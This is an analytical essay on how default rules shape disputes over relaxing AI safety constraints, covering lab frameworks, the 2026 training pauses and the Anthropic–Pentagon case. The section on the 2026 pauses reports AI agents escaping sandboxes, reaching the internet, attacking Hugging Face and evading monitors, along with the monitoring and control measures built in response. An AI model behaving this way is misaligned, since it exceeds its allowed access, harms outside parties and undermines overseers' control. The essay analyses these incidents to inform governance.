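# What happens when parties disagree about relaxing AI safety constraints

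## How the default decides who has leverage

AI safety constraints limit what an AI system may do, or how people may build or use it. A company may train its model to refuse help with weapons, or require a person to approve each payment before an AI agent makes it. A government may cap the computing power used in a single training run, or require a licence to export advanced chips. Few people expect such limits to stay fixed. As tests improve, customers ask for more, and rivals sell less restricted products, somebody eventually proposes *loosening* a constraint, which means removing or weakening it.

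Often no one can relax a safety constraint alone. The change may need approval from both safety staff and executives, from two ministries, or from two states under a treaty. Each person or body that must consent is an *authorizing party* and holds a *veto*, the power to block the change by withholding consent. Since the parties may never agree, every such arrangement sets, in writing or by custom, what happens if they don't. This is the *default outcome*, or default for short, which economists also call the reversion or the fall-back. The default never takes effect when talks succeed, so it is easy to overlook. It still shapes the terms, because each party compares every offer with what it would get by refusing.

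### Four kinds of default

In a hypothetical case, a coding agent works inside a closed test environment. Its developer wants to give it access to the open internet, which requires a safety body's agreement, and after months of argument the two still disagree.

If the constraints stay in place by default, the agent remains offline until both the developer and the safety body sign off. During a deadlock, the developer loses sales, while the safety body can wait. Several proposed bans on advanced AI work the same way and would hold until a vote lifts them.

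If constraints lapse by default, the offline rule ends on a date. The usual device is a *sunset clause*, which ends a rule or a permission on a set date unless someone renews it. When a permission expires, the constraint it lifted returns. Some designs for AI chips work this way, returning the chip to a restrictive *baseline ruleset* when its current rules expire. Similarly, a treaty *snapback* restores suspended restrictions unless a vote keeps them suspended.

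The parties may instead send the question to an *arbiter*, a person or body with the power to decide when they can't agree. In the invented case, this could be the company's board. American officials who disagree over an export licence for AI chips similarly refer the dispute to a higher level.

Finally, a *timeout rule* sets the outcome if a deadline passes without a decision. For example, a developer might ask to put an agent online, and if the safety body doesn't answer within 90 days, the agent goes online on day 91. A timeout rule that treats silence as consent is called *deemed approval*, and the SANDBOX Act, a bill in the US Senate, would apply it to AI waivers. A timeout starts running when someone files a request, unlike a sunset clause, which runs from the day it is drafted.

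All four arrangements are compatible with the rule "both parties must agree". The same dispute between the same people can therefore leave the agent offline in one company and online in another, depending entirely on the deadlock clause. Whoever drafted that clause already made part of the decision, perhaps years before anyone knew what the agent could do. In *The Axiom of Consent*, a preprint on authorization among several agents, Farzulla (2026) lists default rules, vetoes and agenda control as evidence of who controls an outcome, but denies that any of them is by itself evidence of consent. An agent that goes online on day 91 does so under a valid rule, but this doesn't show that the safety body agreed.

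### The agenda-setter model

The standard account of how a default turns into bargaining power comes from local school finance. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) considered an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget to voters. The voters can accept or reject the budget but not amend it. If they reject it, a fallback budget takes effect, which the law sets in advance and the official cannot change. Romer and Rosenthal call this official the agenda setter. The right to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer is called *proposal power*.

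If anyone could propose a rival budget, majority voting would tend towards the budget that the median voter likes best. A setter with a monopoly on proposals can do better for himself, because voters who reject his proposal get the fall-back. Romer and Rosenthal write, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". Suppose the setter wants to spend as much as possible, and each voter has an ideal budget and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. The setter then picks the largest budget that at least half the voters like at least as much as the fall-back. If the fall-back is already below what most voters want and is lowered further, every larger budget that would have passed before still passes, since voters who preferred it to the old fall-back also prefer it to the worse one. Some even larger budgets now pass as well. So the approved budget goes up, or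 at least never down, as the fall-back gets worse.

They illustrate the point with a highway department that wants to tear down a bridge and build a new one. The shabbier the old bridge, the larger the replacement voters will approve, although under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

The same logic applies when two negotiators bargain over an AI system's autonomy on a scale from 0 (it may do nothing) to 10 (it may do anything). The present limit is 2. The developer's ideal is 9 and the safety body's is 3, so both want some loosening. Each side accepts any offer that is at least as close to its ideal as the default, *d*, is. The safety body therefore accepts an offer *x* when |*x* − 3| ≤ |*d* − 3|, and the developer accepts when |*x* − 9| ≤ |*d* − 9|.

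Suppose the constraint persists, so that *d* = 2. The safety body's ideal is 3, one point away, so it will accept anything from 2 to 4. If the developer makes the proposal, it asks for 4 and gets it. If the safety body makes the proposal, it offers 3, and the developer accepts because it prefers 3 to 2. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

| Default if talks fail | Deal if the developer proposes | Deal if the safety body proposes |
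|---|---|---|
| 2: the present limit persists | 4 | 3 |
| 10: the limit lapses | 9 | 8 |
| 0: the system must stop entirely | 6 | 3 |

A lapse moves the deal by five points, no matter who proposes. The right to propose moves it by only one point when the default is 2 or 10. On these numbers, a safety body would give up the right to propose before it gave up the default.

The bottom row shows that when the developer proposes, a default of a total stop produces a looser deal than the present limit does, 6 against 4, even though it looks like the most cautious default available. The safety body dislikes a total stop so much that it will accept a good deal of autonomy to avoid one. For any default *d* from 0 to 3, the developer obtains 6 − *d*, so lowering the default by 1 raises the permission it gets by 1. The best default for the safety body is 3, its own ideal.

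This result depends on two conditions. The developer must hold proposal power, since a safety body that proposes gets 3 under either of the strict defaults. The safety body must also lose something when the system stops, as it might if the agent were patching hospital software. A body whose ideal was 0 would accept nothing above a default of 0, and the effect would vanish. The effect also shrinks if the body minds excess autonomy more than excess restriction. If each point above 3 is twice as bad as a point below it, the developer gets 4.5 under a default of 0 and 3.5 under a default of 2, so the harsher default still leads to the looser outcome, but by one point instead of two.

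When an arbiter will settle the dispute, the ruling that the parties expect is also a default. If both are sure that the arbiter will say 5, neither will accept anything worse for itself than 5. Every other number is worse for at least one of them, so it makes no difference who proposes. If they are unsure of the ruling, they have room to bargain again. For example, if the arbiter is equally likely to say 2 or 10, each side expects to end up four points from its ideal on average, and any deal between 5 and 7 is at least as good for both sides as waiting for the ruling.

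Romer and Rosenthal applied this to sunset clauses. Congress was then considering a bill to reduce waste by requiring federal programmes to seek reauthorization at least every five years. They warned that for programmes a majority was unwilling to lose, the prospect of a zero budget might strengthen the agencies asking for money, and that a fallback budget above zero would restrain spending better.

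### Evidence from Oregon school budgets

The 1978 paper assumed a single vote and complete certainty about what voters wanted. It proposed a test in Oregon but did not run it. Oregon law derived each school district's fall-back budget from a base that was tied to its 1916 spending and grew by 6 percent a year. Districts with a low base had a fall-back near zero, which no serving superintendent had chosen. Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*, reported that 100 of the state's 303 districts had no tax base and had to ask voters for money every year, and that schools had closed in several instances after voters refused.

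Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget elections in 1971 for the coming school year. They examined how each district's proposed spending per student varied with the fall-back, controlling for family income, the local tax cost of an extra dollar per student and the number of pupils per family. They estimated that a district could not run its schools at all with a fall-back below $211 per student; the average first proposal was $957. Districts just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than districts just above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 25 percent, so it is fairly certain that districts below the threshold proposed more, but not how much more.

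Voters' beliefs about the default mattered as much as the default itself. Oregon gave districts an average of about $229 per student in state aid, which alone would have lifted nearly all of them over the threshold for keeping schools open. But the votes were consistent with voters not knowing about almost all of this money. They voted as though rejecting a budget would close schools that could have stayed open, and superintendents got larger budgets as a result.

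Other findings fit the simple model less well. Above the threshold, proposals rose with the fall-back, although the model predicts that they fall. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) had extended the theory to uncertain turnout and repeated votes, and that version does not predict whether proposals rise or fall above the threshold. It also implies that a setter with several attempts should start high and come down, but Oregon's superintendents mostly did not. Of the 42 districts whose first proposal failed, 16 resubmitted the same budget, three raised it, and only ten cut it by more than 2 percent. All 42 passed a budget by the fourth vote. Ladha and colleagues suspect that turnout rose among parents as closure approached and that some opponents changed their minds, in which case the setter had little reason to cut the budget.

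Districts with a low base in 1916 may have differed in some other way that raised spending, and a comparison between districts in one year cannot rule that out. A change in the rule is better evidence. In May 1987, Oregon voters approved an amendment that let districts keep levying as much as voters had last approved (Ballotpedia, *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*). The default moved from little or nothing to last year's levy. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) studied Oregon again in *The twilight of the setter?* and found that this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by using the default as a threat.

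The milder default caused problems of its own. Voters could now refuse a higher levy without closing the schools, and some districts spent years on a frozen levy. By May 1989, according to Mathis, 48 districts were relying on the safety net. Josephine County's school district, perhaps the worst off, had laid off 65 employees in two years and for a time stopped all its buses.

Studies of other years and another state found similar behavior, though it varied with district size. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) found that large Oregon districts relied on inadequate fall-back budgets to win higher spending between 1981 and 1986. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* found that, among 544 New York districts, large ones behaved like budget-maximizers while small ones stayed closer to what the median voter wanted.

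The same mechanism could apply to AI, since it needs only a take-it-or-leave-it offer and a default that one side dreads. The 14.3 percent figure may not carry over, because it comes from Oregon, where thousands of part-time voters faced one professional. A safety body with its own staff can find out what the default really is and may be able to make a counter-offer.

### Stalling and the war of attrition

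In the cases so far, the parties settled immediately. When they can take longer, a party may prefer to delay. *Stalling* means delaying a decision to benefit from the default or from the harm that waiting does to the other side.

Suppose a rule lifts a constraint after a fixed period unless both parties sign a deal before then. The deal on the table is worth 60 to the developer today. Having the constraint lapse completely is worth 100, but each day of waiting costs the developer 0.2 in lost business. With a 90-day timeout, waiting costs 18 and leaves 82, so the developer stalls. With a 300-day timeout, waiting costs 60 and leaves 40, so the developer settles. The developer's choice changes at 200 days, even though the AI system and everyone's view of the risk stay the same.

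The safety body can overcome the 90-day problem with an offer worth 82 to the developer, though 60 would have been enough with a longer deadline. The developer's uncertainty about the deadline also helps the safety body. If the developer thinks someone may extend the deadline at the last minute and leave it with nothing, it should stall only when it puts the chance of a real lapse above 78 percent. A rule under which a plain "no" stops the clock removes the developer's advantage altogether, provided the reviewer says no in time.

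When constraints persist and no date is set, the safety body can more easily wait. If waiting hurts both sides, the result may be a *war of attrition*, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will concede first. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) uses this idea to explain why governments let ruinous deficits and inflation continue when everybody accepts that taxes must rise. Two groups disagree over who will pay, and the one that concedes takes more than half of the burden. Each knows how much the delay hurts itself but can only guess how much it hurts the other. A group concedes when the harm from holding out a moment longer equals the chance that its rival concedes at that moment, multiplied by what it would gain if the rival did. In the model, an even split of the burden brings immediate agreement, a more unequal split lengthens the delay, and greater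 harm from waiting shortens it. If everyone knew which group suffered more, that group would concede immediately, so the delay comes from not knowing how long the rival can hold out. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) tests the model on a large sample of countries and finds that stabilization is more likely in a crisis, early in a new government's term and under strong governments. A dispute over an AI constraint could follow the same pattern, with the developer losing sales and the safety body losing political support, and the date on which one of them conceded would be very weak evidence of whether loosening the constraint was safe.

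### What the models leave out

In the numerical examples, both sides know what each level of autonomy would bring and differ only in their preferences. Real disputes over AI constraints are largely about facts: whether an agent with internet access would do damage, how often, and whether anyone would notice. Two bodies with identical values can then end up at 3 and 9 because they estimate the risk differently, and a test result could move either of them. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) partly relaxes the assumption of full knowledge. In its model, only the setter knows what will follow if the proposal fails, so voters may infer something about the default from the offer. A safety body might likewise read an unusually modest request as a sign that the developer fears a refusal. The model still leaves out the harder case, in which nobody involved knows what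 will follow.

Delay can be worthwhile when it produces evidence, unlike in the stalling example, where each day is pure loss. Suppose loosening a constraint is worth 10 if the system is safe, but there is a one in ten chance that it is unsafe and would do irreversible damage worth 100. A month of testing would settle whether it is safe, at a loss of 1. Loosening today then has an expected value of −1, while waiting for the test has an expected value of 8. If people could instead switch off an unsafe system and repair the damage, losing only 5, loosening today would be worth 8.5, which is better than waiting. The case for waiting therefore depends on the harm being irreversible, which the table of defaults doesn't account for.

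An Oregon district that approved too large a budget could cut it the following year, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, cannot recall the copies. If the default keeps a constraint in place, the parties can still loosen it later, though they lose whatever good the system would have done meanwhile, whereas after a lapse they may be unable to tighten it again. However, outsiders cannot tell whether a safety body is waiting for test results or stalling, and a developer with a 90-day deadline has every reason to say it is stalling.

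## Disagreement inside AI companies about lifting safeguards

In the earlier examples, the developer and the safety body were separate parties, but inside an AI company they usually work for the same chief executive, and the company sets the rules for settling their disputes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out its rules in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents grew out of the idea that once a model can do something dangerous, such as helping people build biological weapons, the company needs stronger safeguards before it goes further. Each company can rewrite its own document.

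### Who decides at OpenAI

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, "can approve or reject these recommendations". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

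Under this rule, the chief executive decides when he or she and the advisers disagree. If the group advises against a release and the chief executive wants it, the release goes ahead unless the board steps in. The chief executive can also delay a release against the group's advice.

The standard everyone is supposed to apply is also loose. OpenAI may deploy a model with High capability, the lower of its two danger levels, once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards don't say how much assurance is enough, which makes the framework a weak commitment. Two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and then whoever has the authority to interpret the phrase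 decides.

OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's current practice is somewhat stricter than the 2025 text. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages: sandboxed research, use by employees and public release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The post says only that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which doesn't guarantee a dissenting researcher a hearing before either body.

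### Who decides at Anthropic

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure the company follows the policy, to decide jointly whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became the Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The two had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. If both had to agree, each had a veto, but an officer who works for the chief executive may find it hard to keep refusing.

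Anthropic (2026) lists the later changes on its policy page, up to version 3.3 of 26 May 2026. The entries don't mention a rule for a split between the two, but they show a larger role for the Trust. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and will eventually elect most of its board. Since version 3.2, the Trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which estimate the dangers of the company's models. It also approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers give the trustees information but don't let them stop a model. They can influence a release indirectly, through the directors they elect, but this would probably take months to have any effect.

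Under the 2025 versions, the chief executive and the officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. The log lists changes made through a similar process. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, and the new version extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed testing. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. Anthropic had a reasonable justification for the longer interval and called the 2025 change minor, but both times it relaxed a rule at about the time the rule became difficult to keep.

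People can also disagree about what the measurements show. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. When a company acts before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did here, the dispute over the threshold matters less.

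State law has begun to limit how quietly an AI company can loosen its safety rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's formal safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The act requires large developers to follow the framework they publish and to publicly explain any material change within 30 days, but nobody outside the company has to approve the change.

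### When a competitor moves first

If its rivals carry on, a company that holds back alone may lose customers without making the world safer. Both policies allow for this.

OpenAI's framework permits it to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

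The last condition slows a race to the bottom but may not stop it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards have a strength of 10 and a rival releases a comparable system at 6. OpenAI could drop to 7. If the rival has the same clause, it can't respond by cutting its own safeguards, because it would have to stay above 7. But without such a clause it can drop to 4, and OpenAI could then drop to 5. The only remaining protection is the condition about overall risk, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself, and each small step in a series might satisfy the condition.

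Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 versions had a similar exception in a footnote. The company might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then publicly acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

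This reverses the default when the facts are in doubt. Anthropic might lack a required safeguard while its staff disagree about how close the nearest rival is or how well that rival protects its models. The old footnote would have kept the pause in place because nobody could show that the exception applied, whereas the new rule lets work continue because nobody can show that Anthropic has a significant lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, cites chief executive Dario Amodei's view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is too short to count as a significant lead, the duty to pause will almost never apply, even when the facts are clear.

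Kaplan defended the change in an interview with *Time*, arguing that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors continued. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

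Critics worry that if every company reasons this way, each can truthfully say that its own contribution to the danger is small while the total keeps growing. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also told *Time* that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's argument assumes that its rivals will do the same thing whatever it does, but Amodei's essay gives reasons to doubt that. He writes that responsible practices at one company push others to adopt them, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If so, a pause by a leading company could slow its rivals a little, which weakens the case for carrying on.

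Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, clarifies that the company can still pause whenever it thinks fit, even when the policy doesn't require it. Staff who want a pause are in a weaker position than before, because they now have to persuade the leadership to pause voluntarily where the policy once required it.

InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. Their proposal would put the burden of proof back on whoever wants to proceed. They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

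### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work in 2026 after their models got out of control during tests. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also reported incidents in cyber evaluations, and in November it announced a further delay that it did not link to any incident. In every case the company itself stopped the work, set the condition for resuming, and judged, or will judge, whether it had met that condition.

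| Work stopped | Condition for resuming | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: training of models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | Stronger containment and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment | Published reports on the July attack |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October: training and internal use of its frontier models | Testing, repairs and better monitoring and shutdown systems | The public learned of the restart on 23 October |
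| Anthropic, summer: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, for several weeks | New practices for evaluators who test models with reduced safeguards | Could comment once Anthropic published its account on 31 August |
| Anthropic, November to January at the earliest: first training stage of its next model | Anthropic's own satisfaction with progress on safety | METR can publish its assessments |

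OpenAI described the August condition only in general terms. It wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), but did not say how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI assessed other paused workloads one by one before letting them resume. It published *Path to Astra*, an account of safeguards for its new Astra model, on 1 September, four days after the largest run had restarted, so outsiders could judge the decision only after the company had acted on it.

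OpenAI's September pause in training is better documented. A model in training had used a configuration error to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI made repairs and then restarted training, 11 days into the pause.

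According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a lower bar than finding no route at all, though it may be a realistic one for software this complex. Outside checking was limited. In an earlier pilot review, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They published on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

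During the summer, OpenAI also adopted a timeout rule that favours caution. When monitoring raises an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Help Net Security reports that if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. A team that wants to keep going therefore gains nothing by stalling. When OpenAI replayed the July attack through its new monitoring, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A 30-minute review would still have left more than a day to stop them. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The rule also depends on staff obeying it when that means pausing a valuable training run.

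Anthropic's later delay began without an emergency. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, would move from November to January. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, the purpose is to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment. If Anthropic isn't satisfied by January, it will extend the delay, so pretraining stays on hold by default. However, Anthropic pays for each extra week and also decides when the safety and security work is good enough. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the cost. Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for 11 days, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

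Anthropic has also begun a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait gives reviewers time to find problems, but it ends automatically, so a reviewer who is still unsure on day 14 needs a separate power to extend it. Amodei's proposals would provide such a power by letting authorities block models that pose unacceptable risks.

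### What an embedded evaluator can do

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators were to verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models were aligned. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement of this kind, with METR, on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), after difficult negotiations. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but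 they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

If METR disagrees with Anthropic about a risk, it can publish its view, and Anthropic can't veto it. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR may then state publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish anything and so may have no way to disclose an unwelcome conclusion.

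A dispute over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research soon tested the arrangement. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the document, where it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's threshold for AI research also involves a doubling, but of the overall rate of AI progress, so a small difference in wording may affect how close the company appears to be to its own limit. The public learned of the disagreement, which would have been unlikely under a company veto, but many of the figures behind it remained redacted.

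A month before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The October terms answer part of this criticism by protecting publication, but they give METR no power to stop a training run or a release. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, where examiners work inside the largest banks (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). The comparison is weak on authority, because a bank examiner represents a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

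### When instructions to the model conflict

Some disagreements reach the model directly. Operators, Anthropic's term for businesses that build products on Claude, give the model written instructions that can contradict each other, often because different employees wrote them at different times. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document about the model's values and conduct published in January 2026, says that when a permissive operator instruction conflicts with a more cautious one, Claude should lean towards the cautious one. Claude should also scrutinise requests to unlock a behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

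OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its 2025 versions ranked OpenAI's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. A later instruction generally replaced an earlier one of the same rank. If two of OpenAI's top-level principles conflicted, the model was to default to inaction.

The two approaches can produce different results from the same instructions. Suppose a pharmacy tells its assistant in March to refer all questions about doses to a pharmacist, and in June adds an instruction to answer them. Under Claude's tie-break, the assistant would keep referring the questions, while under the later-instruction rule it would answer them. If the instructions had come in the opposite order, both rules would lead to a referral. Anthropic's rule protects against a careless permission, but a forgotten restriction may block something the pharmacy now wants. OpenAI's rule follows the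 latest decision, which is usually what a business intends, but it lets a careless addition override an earlier safeguard.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the document now rests on faithfulness to human intent, and that models should work out what users, developers and OpenAI want rather than follow instructions literally. For the pharmacy's assistant, the reason for the June instruction therefore matters more than its date. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the revised document.

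The pharmacy can fairly easily correct a mistake in either direction, because it can delete the unwanted line without asking anyone. A customer that wants one of Anthropic's own limits removed, as the US Department of Defense did in 2026, needs Anthropic's agreement.

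## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a dispute with no agreed default

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024 and accepted Anthropic's limits on it until autumn 2025. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, mostly from undisputed facts, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

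The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security customers. The usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. The two uses it ruled out were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and strikes a target without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

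In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all of the department's contracts for AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, kept exchanging drafts, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

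Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but demanded that it accept all lawful uses by that Friday, 27 February. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the deadline as 5:01 p.m., while Lin gives it as 5:00 p.m. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

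Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes.

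### How the government replaced the default

The two sides had not agreed on what would happen if they deadlocked. Anthropic expected that either its limits would stay in force or the Pentagon would leave. Hegseth's January order made keeping the limits unacceptable to the Pentagon, which could still have bought from another company. His threats added two more possible outcomes.

| If talks fail | The two limits | Cost to Anthropic | Position of the Pentagon |
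|---|---|---|---|
| The contract's terms apply | Stay | At most, the value of the agreement | Keeps Claude with the limits, or switches supplier |
| Designation and bans | Stay, but the Pentagon drops Claude | By its own estimate, billions of dollars of 2026 revenue | Must replace Claude within about six months |
| Defense Production Act order | The government overrides them | Loses control over military use | Keeps Claude without the limits |

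In the Oregon school votes, the law fixed the fall-back budget and superintendents could only take advantage of it, but Hegseth could choose a new fall-back in the middle of the talks, using powers that had nothing to do with the contract. This made refusing far more expensive for Anthropic. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so a loss of even $2 billion in 2026 would be 20 times that. The loss estimate comes from Anthropic's own evidence in court and assumes that every measure stayed in force.

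Anthropic's expectations about the courts also mattered. Suppose the sanctions would cost $3 billion and Anthropic thought there was an even chance that judges would cancel them. Refusing would then cost $1.7 billion on average, which is the $200 million agreement plus half of the $3 billion. A company that valued the two limits at $1 billion would refuse under the contract's default and give in under the new one.

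Anthropic refused anyway, so on these numbers it must have valued the limits more, or feared the sanctions less. The company said that dropping the limits would erode the purpose its founders had set it up for. The threats may also have looked weak, because Hegseth was proposing to treat the same product either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic could reasonably have concluded that the Pentagon would be reluctant to lose Claude. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Hendrix notes a report from the same day that the military was using Claude in the war with Iran.

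A threat is also less effective if giving in doesn't remove it. Government lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of what the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that accepting the clause on 27 February wouldn't have spared Anthropic the sanctions. If Anthropic had suspected this at the time, it would have had less reason to accept.

### Two courts and two statutes

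Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the statutes to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Lin in San Francisco.

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the President's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation challenged in her court. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In effect, she restored the contract's default, under which the Pentagon could switch to another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for refusing. On 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

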